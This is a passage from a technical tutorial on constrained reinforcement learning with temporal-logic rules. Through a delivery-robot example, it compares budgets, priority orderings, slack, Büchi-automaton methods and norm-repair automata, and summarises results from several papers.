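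A designer can instead change what the budget covers. The translation function could emit one symbol when the robot steers into the corridor and another when it drifts in, with a budget of zero for steering and 0.05 for drifting. This excludes the route through the corridor but still allows the shortcut on half of all deliveries. A stricter rule would permit an action only if its own probability of causing a violation is at most 0.05. The robot must then take the detour every time, and its reward falls to 1. Even this limit applies only to single deliveries, so the risk still accumulates over a shift.

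## Constraints on what must eventually or repeatedly happen

Every cost discussed so far arises at the step where the robot breaks a safety rule. Suppose the operator adds that the robot must always eventually return to its charger. In LTL this is G F charge, where "charge" holds at each step the robot spends on the charger. As with any liveness rule, no finite run breaks it, since the robot may still return. No finite run satisfies it either, because a robot that has returned a hundred times may still leave for good. A cost of 1 at the moment of violation would therefore never arise, and a robot that leaves the charger and never comes back would meet a budget of zero.

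### Büchi acceptance

Büchi automata, which ACQL also uses, accept an infinite run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for the charger rule needs only two states. The symbol "charge" leads to the accepting state, "at charger", and every other symbol leads to "away". Accepted runs comply with the rule, whereas the accepting state of the parcel automaton represented a violation.

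Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every LTL formula. The standard example is F G parked, which means that from some point on the robot stays parked forever. A deterministic automaton would have to recognise that point, which can't be determined from a finite run. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton guesses it instead. From its initial part, the automaton may jump without reading a symbol to a second part, which is deterministic and contains all the accepting states. For F G parked, the initial part is a single waiting state. The jump leads to the accepting state "committed", where the automaton remains while the robot is parked. If the robot moves, the automaton enters a dead state.

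*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin et al., 2024) turns each jump into an extra action that changes the automaton state but not the environment. The agent in effect declares when it will stay parked. Some automata with guesses are unsuitable because the right guess may depend on future events. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez et al., 2025) uses automata that are "good for MDPs", meaning that guessing never lowers the best achievable probability of satisfying the rule. Every omega-regular rule has such an automaton.

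### End components

Suppose the robot in the hall can wait, drive to the charger and back, or make a delivery by a ramp. The ramp trip normally ends back in the hall, but with probability 0.1 the robot slides into the basement and can't get out.

An end component is a set of states with one or more actions chosen for each state. These actions never lead out of the set, and they make every state in it reachable from every other. The hall and the charger form an end component with the actions for waiting and for driving between them. Taking the ramp is not one of these actions, because it may lead out of the set. The hall alone, with only the waiting action, is a smaller end component, and the basement is a third.

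Under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever in a run form an end component with probability 1. A run therefore satisfies a Büchi condition if it settles in an end component of the product and keeps visiting an accepting state there. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. An agent that has reached an accepting end component can visit all of the component's states infinitely often by choosing at random among the component's actions. If the model is known, a program can find the accepting end components from the graph of possible transitions and then maximise the probability of reaching one.

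The robot can violate the charger rule in two ways. If it slides into the basement, the violation is certain from that step on, and a designer who knows the building can assign a cost of 1 there. The robot can also wait in the hall forever, but then no single step makes the violation certain, because it could still drive to the charger at any time. A cost for entering the basement therefore limits the risk that the robot gets trapped, but not the risk that it waits in the hall forever.

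### Deadlines and running costs

A robot that returns to its charger at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on satisfies G F charge, although the gaps between charges grow without limit. If its battery lasts 500 steps, "always return within 500 steps" expresses the operator's intent better. This is a safety rule, and an automaton with about 500 states can check it by counting the steps since the last charge.

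Other rules have no natural deadline, and imposing one can make them impossible to keep. Suppose people sometimes block the corridor, so that each return takes more than 500 steps with probability 0.001. In an endless run, the robot will eventually miss a 500-step deadline with probability 1, even though it returns every time. A zero budget is then infeasible for the rule with the deadline but not for the original rule.

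A designer can also assign a cost of 1 to every step until the goal is met. For a goal that has to be met once, such as setting down a parcel, the undiscounted total cost is the time the robot takes to do so. Any finite budget on the expected total forces the robot to set the parcel down with probability 1, but it also limits the expected delay, which the rule did not. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying the parcel forever has a total cost of only 100. A budget of 5 would therefore let the robot keep the parcel forever in 5 per cent of runs if it set the parcel down immediately in the others.

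For a repeated goal, this cost can be lower for a robot that fails the goal than for one that meets it. Suppose robot A meets the goal by spending one step in every hundred on the charger, while robot B fails it by staying there for the first 500 steps and then leaving for good. With the same discount factor, the cost of time away is 98.4 for A and 0.66 for B. The undiscounted average per step ranks them correctly, at 0.99 for A and 1 for B, but the robot with ever longer gaps also meets the goal and has the same average as B.

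### Discounting only at accepting visits

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) proposed a signal that ignores the time between visits. In their method, eventual discounting, the agent earns a reward for each visit to an accepting state, and the discount applies only when such a visit occurs. Shah and colleagues write its expected value as

V_π = E[ Σ_t Γ_t r(b_t) ], with Γ_t = γ_φ^(j_t)

Here b_t is the automaton state, r is 1 for accepting states and 0 otherwise, j_t is the number of accepting visits through step t, and γ_φ is a discount factor for the formula. A run with n accepting visits has value γ_φ + γ_φ² + … + γ_φ^n, regardless of how many steps separate the visits.

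The value approaches its maximum after finitely many visits, so it can still rank policies wrongly. With γ_φ = 0.9, a run that complies is worth 9 and a run that stops after ten visits is worth 5.9. A policy that always stops after ten visits therefore ranks above one that complies in 60 per cent of runs and never visits the charger in the rest, which is worth 5.4. Raising γ_φ to 0.99 reverses the order, because the first policy is then worth 9.5 and the second 59.4. But a policy that always stops after 100 visits is then worth 62.8, which is again more than the policy that sometimes complies. How close γ_φ must be to 1 depends on how many visits an agent can make before it fails, which a learner in an unknown environment can't know in advance.

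Shah and colleagues use this value as a constraint. They look for the policy with the highest task reward among those that satisfy the formula with the highest achievable probability, so their problem has no budget for violations. They replace that probability with V_π and maximise

J_R(π) + λ V_π

with a fixed λ. If every policy that falls short of the highest V_π does so by more than some gap g, it is enough that λ exceeds (R_max − R_min) / (g(1 − γ)), where R_max and R_min bound the reward of one step. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and g = 0.01, this is 10,000. A gap is plausible among finitely many deterministic policies. But a robot that chooses the ramp with a tiny probability can come as close to the maximum as one likes, so random policies may leave no gap. Shah and colleagues concede that the condition is often impossible to check, and set λ by experiment.

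### Cycle experience replay

A reward for visiting accepting states is sparse. If the task reward is easier to earn, the agent may learn to collect it and never discover the formula's reward. Cycle experience replay (CyclER) rewards partial progress through the automaton.

In one environment, FlatWorld, a point moves in a plane with coloured regions. It must keep visiting red, yellow and green and never enter blue, and it earns task reward in small purple regions. Before training, the program lists every minimal path from the automaton's initial state to an accepting state, and every minimal path from one accepting state to the next, called a cycle. After each episode, it splits the run at each visit to an accepting state and compares each stretch with the listed paths or cycles. A transition that belongs to a path of length |c| earns 1/|c|, but only once before the next accepting visit.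 The agent receives the rewards for whichever path gives the highest total.

Suppose the point has visited red and then green. One path requires all three colours at once and gives 0. Another requires red and then yellow and green together, and gives 1/2. A third requires red, green and yellow in turn and gives 2/3, so the program uses that one. Choosing after the episode matters because the automaton includes paths that are impossible in the environment, such as the one that requires yellow and green together, since those regions don't overlap. Like the counterfactual updates described earlier, the method uses a known automaton to reinterpret recorded experience.

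If each proposition has a robustness measure, the program can also reward movement towards the next transition. This reward is the increase in robustness from one state to the next, scaled by the range of possible values and the length of the path.

Shah and colleagues tested this denser version in two environments from Safety-Gymnasium. In Zones, a robot must keep visiting four coloured regions, and hazards reduce its task reward. In Buttons, it must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles. All agents used PPO. LCER, the method of Voloshin and colleagues, combines eventual discounting with counterfactual replay. TLTL and BHNR are earlier methods that derive rewards from robustness. Each cell gives the average number of accepting visits per run, followed by the task reward.

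| Method | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
| LCER | 0.0 / 103.4 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 / 118.8 |
| LCER, trained without task reward | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0.0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0.0 / −4.0 | 0.0 / 9.6 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0.0 / −0.8 | 0.0 / 35.8 |

Only CyclER completed the rounds in all three environments. LCER did poorly even without a competing task reward, so competition from that reward explains only part of the problem. The results are for the best policies found during training, averaged over 50 runs, and Shah and colleagues chose λ separately for each method.

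About two visits per run does not establish that the agents would keep visiting forever, and no finite test could. The runs were longer than those used in training, which makes it more plausible that the agents would continue. The count also does not measure what happens after the last visit, so an agent that completes two rounds and then enters the blue region scores the same as one that completes two rounds and avoids it.

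The choice of λ had an abrupt effect in FlatWorld. At λ = 100, the agent made no accepting visits and earned a task reward of 62.7. At λ = 300, it made 2.0 visits and earned 37.2, and at λ = 400, it made 2.1 visits and earned 34.3. An agent trained with CyclER but without task reward made 2.2 visits and earned 27.4, compared with 2.0 visits and 45.3 for the agent in the table, so including task reward in training increased the reward earned with a similar number of visits.

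### Why no number of samples is always enough

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that a learner can meet the usual "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that, for some fixed H, the first H steps determine whether a run complies. To meet the standard, the learner must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

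Their argument works with two doors. Suppose one door opens with probability p at each attempt and leads to the charger, while the other also opens with probability p but leads to the basement. A robot that keeps trying the right door reaches the charger with probability 1, however small p is, and a robot that keeps trying the wrong one never does. Until a door opens, the learner has no evidence about which is which. The chance that neither opens in N attempts is (1 − p)^N, and a guess is then no better than a coin toss. A learner that must succeed whichever way round the doors are therefore needs

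N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is 22 attempts if p = 0.1 and 2,302 if p = 0.001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of attempts that depends only on ε, δ and the size of the problem is enough. A simulator that can start from any state doesn't help. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the algorithms needed more samples as p fell.

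A learner given the rule "never enter the basement" fails with the same doors, so the theorem covers safety rules too, including the parcel rule if the robot runs forever. A fixed horizon removes the difficulty. Within H steps a door opens with probability at most Hp, so if Hp is below ε, the loss from a wrong guess is less than ε. Discounting has a similar effect, which is why the sample bounds for discounted problems could leave out p. The rule "always return within 500 steps" is not finitary despite its deadline, because it applies forever. Limiting it to a shift of 1,000 steps makes it finitary.

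Alur and colleagues proved a weaker version of the theorem at about the same time, according to Yang and colleagues. The theorem doesn't rule out algorithms that converge eventually, or that report whatever accuracy they have reached, even if that accuracy is too poor to be useful. A learner can also obtain a guarantee if it knows more about the environment, such as a lower bound on p.

### An objective and a constraint together

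In *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, the earlier version of their work on policy types, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) maximise the probability of satisfying one omega-regular formula while keeping the probability of satisfying another at or above a threshold τ. For the robot, the objective could be to keep visiting the loading bay, and the constraint could be to keep returning to the charger with probability at least 0.9. This constraint is equivalent to a budget of 0.1 on the probability of failure.

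With a known model, their linear program works on maximal end components, meaning end components that no larger end component contains. Its variables are the probabilities that a run settles in each component or leaves it by each exit. In one of their examples, action a leads with probability 0.75 to a component where the agent can satisfy both formulas, and otherwise to a trap where it satisfies neither. Action b leads to a component where the agent can satisfy only the constraint. With τ = 0.9, the agent takes a in 40 per cent of runs, so it ends up in the trap with probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and satisfies the objective with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

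If the model is unknown, the algorithm estimates it from experience and solves the linear program for the estimate. The loss in the objective and any shortfall in the constraint both go to zero in the limit, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The theorem of Yang and colleagues implies that this method can't guarantee a given accuracy after a given time.

Most learning algorithms work with rewards rather than formulas. For a single formula, Le and colleagues (2024) found a translation into long-run average reward that preserves optimal policies even when the transition probabilities are unknown. Applying it separately to the objective and the constraint fails. The translation rewards the agent for one particular way of satisfying the formula, so some runs that satisfy it receive no reward. This is harmless with one formula, because the agent can choose a run that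 is rewarded.

Suppose the robot can drive freely between the loading bay and the charger and must visit the charger infinitely often with probability 1. A robot that alternates between them satisfies both formulas. But the separate translation of the constraint may reward only a robot that eventually parks on the charger. The translated constraint then forces the robot to park, so it never visits the loading bay again. Wagner and colleagues give a two-state example of this failure.

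Their repair makes the two reward signals share a memory. The agent uses an additional action to commit to one end component. If that component allows both formulas to be satisfied, both signals give a reward of 1 at every step while the agent moves back and forth between the formulas' accepting states by shortest paths. If the agent leaves the prescribed path, the rewards stop until it discovers a transition it has not seen, after which it may commit again. An optimal policy for this constrained average-reward problem is also optimal for the original one. The repair requires a large memory, because the machine has to record which transitions the agent has seen. A program can track this record as it grows, but it can list all possible records in advance only for the smallest problems.

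### A sample bound for recurrence

The 2026 revision focuses on recurrence. The agent should visit one set of states infinitely often and must, with at least a given probability, also visit a second set infinitely often. The algorithm collapses each maximal end component into a single state with an action "stay". Choosing "stay" ends the run with one of four results, depending on whether the component contains states from both sets, only the first, only the second, or neither. Every run of the collapsed problem ends, so expected visits are finite and an ordinary linear program over them can solve it. In the real environment, the agent carries out "stay" by taking shortest paths to the states it has to revisit. If it has to alternate between the two sets, one bit of memory records which it visited last.

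Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for each pair of state and action is of order

1/p + B/ε²

Here p is the smallest positive transition probability, and ε is the required accuracy of the satisfaction probabilities. B bounds the expected number of steps that a stationary policy spends in transient states, which are those it eventually leaves for good. With p = 0.001, B = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 1 million.

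The first term covers the samples needed to find out which transitions are possible. Missing one transition can make a set of states look like an end component when the agent will in fact eventually leave it, however small that transition's probability, because the run is endless. The second term covers the samples needed to estimate where runs end up. If a robot leaves the hall with probability 1/B per step, for either the charger or the basement, then estimating the share of each to within ε takes about 1/ε² departures, and each departure takes B samples on average. Wagner and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which is why the revision's title calls the method near-optimal.

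The bound is consistent with the impossibility theorem because p and B are properties of the environment. A learner without a lower bound on p can't tell when it has enough samples. The bound also assumes a generative model, which lets the learner sample from any state at any time. A real robot that has slid into the basement can't collect another sample from the hall.

### Learning in one endless run

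Kazemi and colleagues use neither a simulator nor resets. Their agent learns in one uninterrupted run, in a communicating environment, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. The building with the basement is not communicating, but adding a lift to the basement would make it so.

Kazemi and colleagues restrict the rules to absolute liveness properties, meaning that a compliant run remains compliant when any finite prefix is added to it. The charger rule has this property. So does "eventually set a parcel down", but its automaton moves to a "done" state and never leaves. The product of a communicating environment with such an automaton is not communicating, so the guarantees of average-reward algorithms no longer apply. Kazemi and colleagues modify the specification and its reward machine so that the product remains communicating. Absolute liveness makes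 restarting the automaton harmless, because a run that complies from the restart onward also complies as a whole.

Their agent uses Differential Q-learning, which replaces discounting with a running estimate r̄ of the average reward. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the error that drives learning is

r − r̄ + max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The algorithm adjusts both Q and r̄ in proportion to this error. In experiments, it reliably found optimal policies in the endless setting, including in cases where earlier methods failed because the product was not communicating. With resets, its training time was competitive with that of the earlier methods. A second version maximises an average task reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the rule.

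In a communicating environment, the best achievable probability of satisfying an absolute liveness rule is either 0 or 1, so a budget is not needed to allow for unavoidable risk. If a robot can keep returning to its charger forever with probability 1, a 5 per cent tolerance only permits it to stop returning in up to one run in twenty.

Prohibitions fall outside this class because a single bad step at the beginning violates them. Kazemi and colleagues point out that any formula φ can be turned into an absolute liveness rule by writing Fφ, which requires φ to hold from some point on. The parcel rule, rewritten this way, would let the robot carry any number of parcels through the wet corridor, as long as it eventually stopped.

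## Priority orderings compared with budgets

The second algorithm of Kazemi and colleagues ranks the rule above the reward, so it needs no budget. This ranking is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. For the delivery robot, it means finding the policies with the fewest expected violations and then choosing the one among them with the highest reward.

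Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend an ordering to designers who want a policy to be as safe as possible but don't know what level of safety the environment allows. They define it for objectives J_1, …, J_m in descending priority. Π_0 contains all policies, and each further set narrows the previous one:

Π_i = the policies in Π_{i−1} whose J_i is within ε_i of the highest J_i in Π_{i−1}

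If every ε_i is zero, the policies in Π_m are lexicographically optimal. To put a rule first, the designer sets J_1 = −J_C and J_2 = J_R.

### An algorithm for ordered objectives

The value-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues learns a separate estimate Q_i for each objective. One step of learning goes as follows:

1. With a small probability, the agent explores by taking a random action. Otherwise it starts with a list of all actions.
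2. It finds the highest Q_1 on the list and removes every action whose Q_1 is more than a tolerance τ below it.
3. It does the same with Q_2 and each lower objective in turn, then picks at random from the actions that remain.
4. After acting, it moves each Q_i towards the reward just received plus the discounted best Q_i in the next state. That maximum covers only actions that survive the higher objectives there.

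Without the restriction in step 4, the robot would value its approach to the fork at 2, the reward of a shortcut it will never take.

The tolerance τ is necessary because the estimated costs of equally safe actions almost never agree exactly. Suppose two dry routes earn rewards of 1 and 1.5, and their estimated costs are 0.0003 and 0.0004. With τ = 0, as in a 1998 algorithm by Gábor and colleagues, the agent would choose the first route because of this noise, even though the second earns more.

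For finite problems, Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action and τ is below the smallest difference between the values of two actions. They presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference, because otherwise the condition would fail whenever two actions tie, and without ties the lower objectives would never affect the choice. A designer can't know this difference in advance. For any other τ, the loss on each of the top two objectives is at most τ/(1−γ) in the limit, which is 0.1 for τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99.

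No such bound exists for the third objective or any below it. Suppose the operator ranks dry parcels first, a clear fire door second and reward third. Route A wets a parcel with probability 0.001, blocks the door with probability 0.1 and earns 2. Route B wets a parcel with probability 0.0012, never blocks the door and earns nothing. Under a strict ordering, the operator chooses A. With τ = 0.0005, both routes are acceptable on the first objective and B is better on the second, so a tiny tolerance on wet parcels lowers the reward from 2 to 0.

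A second version of the algorithm works with policy gradients and uses a Lagrange multiplier. It improves the policy on the first objective until that settles at some level k_1, and then solves

maximise J_2 subject to J_1 ≥ k_1 − τ

In terms of cost, the constraint is a budget set at τ above the lowest expected cost the algorithm has found. The priority ordering therefore still involves a budget, but the algorithm sets it, not the operator. A positive τ ensures that Slater's condition holds, and τ shrinks during training.

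### Experiments with safety as the first objective

Skalse and colleagues compared their agents with three methods that maximise reward under limits on expected cost, on both reward and cost, or on the value-at-risk. They ran each method ten times in each of three environments. In the environment where a cart must balance a pole without leaving a safe region, most methods learned fairly safe policies. Among these, the value-based lexicographic agent earned the most reward, while the two policy-gradient versions incurred less cost but earned less reward.

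In a grid world with unsafe squares, the environment moved the agent in a random direction on 10 per cent of steps. The value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. This may be optimal under the priority ordering, since staying away from unsafe squares avoids the risk of being pushed onto one, even if the agent never reaches its goal. But the policy-gradient versions, which used the same ordering, earned more reward than any of the constrained methods, with more violations than the value-based agent.

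The third task was to drive a car through a busy intersection. All the methods increased their reward, but none had noticeably fewer collisions than a random driver. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because their agents turned to the second objective when the first proved too hard, but an operator who ranked safety first might prefer that the car stay still.

Skalse and colleagues also varied the number of objectives in randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, and found that learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives. This result would be less impressive if actions rarely tied in these problems, because the lower objectives would then seldom affect the choice of action. In a strict ranking of 200 traffic rules, the lower 199 might likewise hardly ever matter, because almost any two manoeuvres differ slightly in their risk of breaking the top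 rule.

### A difference of one in ten thousand

If the detour never leads into the corridor, a strict ordering and a zero budget both keep the robot on the detour. Now suppose the detour also has a damp spot. The robot breaks the rule with probability 0.001 on the detour and 0.0011 on the shortcut. The detour still earns 1 and the shortcut still earns 2.

Under the priority ordering, the agent takes the detour and gives up half the reward to prevent one wet parcel in 10,000 deliveries. It would do so even if the shortcut earned a reward of a million. A zero budget is infeasible because both routes can violate the rule, but a learner with a multiplier would still end up on the detour once its rising λ exceeds 1/0.0001 = 10,000. A budget of 0.002 allows the shortcut on every delivery.

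To learn which route is safer, the robot would need about 840,000 deliveries by each route for the difference of 0.0001 to be twice its standard error. At 50 deliveries a day, that would take 46 years per route. Until then, chance largely determines which route the robot selects under a strict ordering.

### Slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, relax the ordering with slack, a small loss that the designer accepts on a higher-priority objective to improve a lower-priority one. They write that a strict ordering "can be too rigid" because it rules out even a large saving in return for a minimal risk. Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extend the idea to agents that observe only part of their surroundings. In their example, a car should keep its travel time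 short and drive autonomously for as much of the trip as possible. A little slack on travel time lets the car choose a slightly longer road on which it can drive itself.

If the slack ε applies to the expected cost of a whole run, the robot may use any policy with

J_C(π) ≤ d_min + ε

where d_min is the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves. This is a budget of d_min + ε. With d_min = 0.001, a slack of 0.001 has the same effect as a budget of 0.002, and the best policy may again have to randomise.

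Slack and budgets still differ if conditions change, because slack is relative to what is achievable and a budget is absolute. Suppose a leak raises the violation probabilities to 0.01 for the detour and 0.0105 for the shortcut. With slack, the robot keeps taking the shortcut, and parcels get wet at nearly ten times the old rate. The budget of 0.002 becomes infeasible, so the operator can tell that something is wrong but not what the robot should do in the meantime.

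A designer can combine a priority ordering with a budget by first minimizing the excess over a threshold, max(J_C − d, 0), and then maximizing the reward. Policies within the threshold then count as equally safe, and if no policy meets it, the robot keeps violations as rare as it can. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concerns orderings with such thresholds. The table shows what the robot chooses under each formulation for three pairs of violation probabilities, with the detour's probability listed first.

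| Formulation | 0 and 0.1 | 0.001 and 0.0011 | 0.01 and 0.0105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ordering | detour | detour | detour |
| Ordering with a slack of 0.001 | shortcut on 1% of deliveries | shortcut | shortcut |
| Zero budget | detour | infeasible | infeasible |
| Budget of 0.002 | shortcut on 2% of deliveries | shortcut | infeasible |
| Ordering with a threshold of 0.002 | shortcut on 2% of deliveries | shortcut | detour |

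The tolerance τ of Skalse and colleagues is also a form of slack, but it applies to each decision separately. With τ = 0.001 and probabilities of 0 and 0.1, the robot always takes the detour and doesn't randomise. But over a shift of 50 deliveries, the robot may accept up to 0.001 extra violations each time, or 0.05 in total. To limit the total to 0.001, the designer would have to set τ = 0.00002, and the robot would then avoid the shortcut in the damp building again.

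Slack can also apply to the task reward. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use an ordering with slack to reduce negative side effects, which arise when an agent pursues its primary objective with a model that leaves out parts of the real world. If the robot's reward comes first, with a slack of 1 per delivery, and avoiding wet parcels comes second, the robot takes the detour. The designer then chooses how much reward to give up for safety instead of how many violations to tolerate.

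### Ordered omega-regular objectives

Hahn and colleagues (2023) study orderings in which every objective is an omega-regular formula. Wagner and colleagues point out that these can express only constraints that must hold with probability 1. For example, if "keep returning to the charger" ranks above "keep visiting the loading bay" and some policy achieves the first with probability 1, the ordering excludes every policy that doesn't. An operator who would accept 90 per cent cannot specify that threshold. If the best achievable probability is 95 per cent, the ordering requires 95 per cent, whereas a constraint with probability 1 would be infeasible.

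When satisfying a formula takes priority over maximizing a discounted reward, there may be no best policy. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step away from the charger. Any policy that keeps returning could earn slightly more by delaying its first return by one step, but a robot that never returns breaks the rule. A deadline for each return solves this problem.

### Tasks that no policy can complete

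Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, consider tasks such as visiting two places infinitely often when obstacles surround one of them. Every policy satisfies this task with probability 0, so ranking policies by that probability doesn't help choose between them.

In the relaxed product, the agent chooses both a movement and the symbol that the automaton reads, which need not match what happened. If the robot finds the charging room locked, it can have the automaton read "charge" anyway and continue its round. Each mismatch has a violation cost equal to the number of propositions that would have to change for the real events to permit the automaton's transition, weighted by the probability of those events. Skipping the charger has a violation cost of 1 per round if the events are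 certain. An accepted run completes the original task if and only if its total violation cost is zero.

Cai and colleagues put meeting the automaton's acceptance condition in the relaxed product first and keeping the violation cost low second. They prove that acceptance is always possible in the relaxed product, since the agent can supply whatever symbols the automaton needs. Meeting the first goal therefore doesn't ensure any real compliance, which depends entirely on the second.

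The learning algorithm doesn't enforce the ranking directly either. It applies Q-learning to a single reward, which is 10 for reaching an accepting state minus β times the violation cost, with β between 4 and 8 in the experiments. The proof that acceptance takes priority requires values of β that depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

The violation cost of a prohibition can be surprisingly low. Suppose the robot carries a parcel through the wet corridor for 15 steps. Replacing "wet" with a blank at each step would cost 15. But having the automaton read "drop" just before the robot enters costs only 1, because the automaton is then in "not carrying" and the 15 wet steps add no cost. The violation cost is thus the lowest cost of falsifying the record, which may have little to do with the damage.

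In one experiment, a simulated robot had to keep visiting three bases and a supply station while avoiding obstacles. Cells around one base contained obstacles with some probability. The learned policy visited that base when the probability was low and skipped it when the probability was high. The policy therefore trades the prohibition on hitting obstacles against the duty to visit bases within one formula, although its behavior here seems sensible. Cai and colleagues suggest splitting the task between two automata, one for the hard part, which the agent must always satisfy, and a relaxed one for the soft part.

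They also tested a service robot in a simulated office, where it had to keep visiting six rooms and never enter a forbidden one. With two doors closed, it tried to complete the rest of its round. The task was infeasible even with all doors open, because a navigation error could take the robot into the forbidden room and eventually would in an endless run. *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) computes cost-optimal policies from a known model for tasks that end but that the robot may be unable to finish.

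### Partial orders of rules

An operator with many rules may be able to rank only some of them. Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, allow such partial rankings. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Suppose avoiding injury ranks above both keeping parcels dry and keeping the fire door clear, and those two are not ranked against each other. A run that wets a parcel is then better than one that injures someone, but not comparable with one that blocks the door. The engineer must add a way for the robot to choose between runs that are not comparable.

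According to Berducci and Grosu, researchers have used rulebooks to evaluate a planner's behaviour and to generate difficult test scenarios. Both uses compare individual runs, but a learning agent has to compare policies, each of which can produce many different runs. If it compares policies by their expected violations of each rule, a difference of 0.0001 on a high-ranked rule can override any differences on lower-ranked rules.

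Berducci and Grosu instead rank classes of requirements, with safety above the target and the target above comfort. In their example, a cart balancing a pole must pass beneath a hanging obstacle. An upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart has to sacrifice comfort to reach the target, letting the pole tilt far and then recovering before it falls. The safety requirements, such as not dropping the pole and not leaving the track, are not ranked against each other.

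In the CMDP, safety does not have strict priority if its budgets are positive, because the agent may then accept some violations to reach the target more often. Comfort is part of a potential-based reward that combines the requirements, weighted by class. These reward terms cancel over a run, so comfort can speed up or redirect learning, but it shouldn't change which policy is best, even between two policies that are equally safe and successful.

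Before adopting a new policy, the algorithm estimates the new policy's performance from data collected under an earlier one, and requires high confidence that safety won't get worse. The agent therefore doesn't have to try a dangerous policy to find out that it is dangerous.

### Which rules suit which formulation

A zero budget suits acts that the robot controls, such as steering into the corridor. The robot can always refrain from these, so if the budget is infeasible, the model or the rule probably contains a mistake. A positive budget suits accidents for which someone can state an acceptable rate. If an insurer covers one wet parcel in 500, the operator needs to know whether that rate is achievable in the building. If the robot only kept wet parcels as rare as possible, the operator would not learn that the rate was unachievable.

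A priority ordering is better than a budget for rules that still matter when full compliance is impossible. If the robot's brakes fail on a ramp, it should make injury as unlikely as it can, and a budget it cannot meet does not help it do that. The ordering should be short, and it needs slack or a threshold unless the operator would give up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk.

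Relaxed tasks suit duties that are worth doing even in part, such as emptying the bins in every open room. They suit prohibitions poorly because the agent can choose the lowest-cost description of what it did.

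## Obligations, permissions and duties that arise after a violation

Some rules also cover what should happen after someone breaks them. Suppose the delivery robot moves to a hospital, where the staff forbid it to enter an isolation ward but require it to leave at once if it does. The second duty applies only after the robot has broken the first, which makes it a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to make sure an order goes out next.

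In deontic logic, the logic of norms, the obligation O(α|β) requires α whenever β holds. A prohibition F(α|β) is an obligation to refrain from α. An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm explicitly allows it, usually as an exception to a prohibition. The robot has weak permission to use the hospital's main hall, which no rule mentions. If the staff allow it into the ward whenever a nurse calls, it has strong permission to enter the ward at those times.

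### An automaton with room for repair

Let "ward" hold at each step the robot spends in the ward. The duty to stay out is then G ¬ward, and the duty to leave at the next step if inside is G (ward → X ¬ward). The conjunction of the two formulas is equivalent to the first alone, because a run that satisfies the first contains no ward step and so satisfies the second as well. Compiling the conjunction therefore loses the duty to leave. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, count this among the main difficulties of using LTL for norms.

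The compiled automaton has the states "clear" and "violated", with no exit from "violated". Leaving the ward doesn't lower the total cost, whether the designer assigns a cost to entering "violated" or to every step in it, so the robot will stay if it earns any reward in the ward.

An automaton with four states restores the reason to leave:

| State | If the next symbol is "ward" | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
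| clear | go to "entered", cost 1 | stay in "clear" |
| entered | go to "overstaying", cost 1 | go to "repaired" |
| overstaying | stay in "overstaying", cost 1 | go to "repaired" |
| repaired | go to "entered", cost 1 | stay in "repaired" |

A run without an entry now costs 0, an entry followed by an immediate exit costs 1, and a stay of n steps in the ward costs n. As intended, complying costs least, followed by violating and repairing, then violating and staying. "Repaired" has the same costs as "clear", but it records that the robot has been inside. The designer needs that record if the repair also includes, say, cleaning the wheels before the next delivery.

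The order holds for a single entry at a given time. Ten repaired entries cost as much as one stay of ten steps, although the staff might think the long stay much worse. Raising the cost of each further step to 5 makes the long stay cost 46, but the robot can then spend ten steps inside for a cost of 10 by stepping out and back in after each one. Discounting can also reverse the order. With a discount factor of 0.99, a repaired entry at the start of a run costs 1, while a two-step stay that begins at step 100 costs 0.73.

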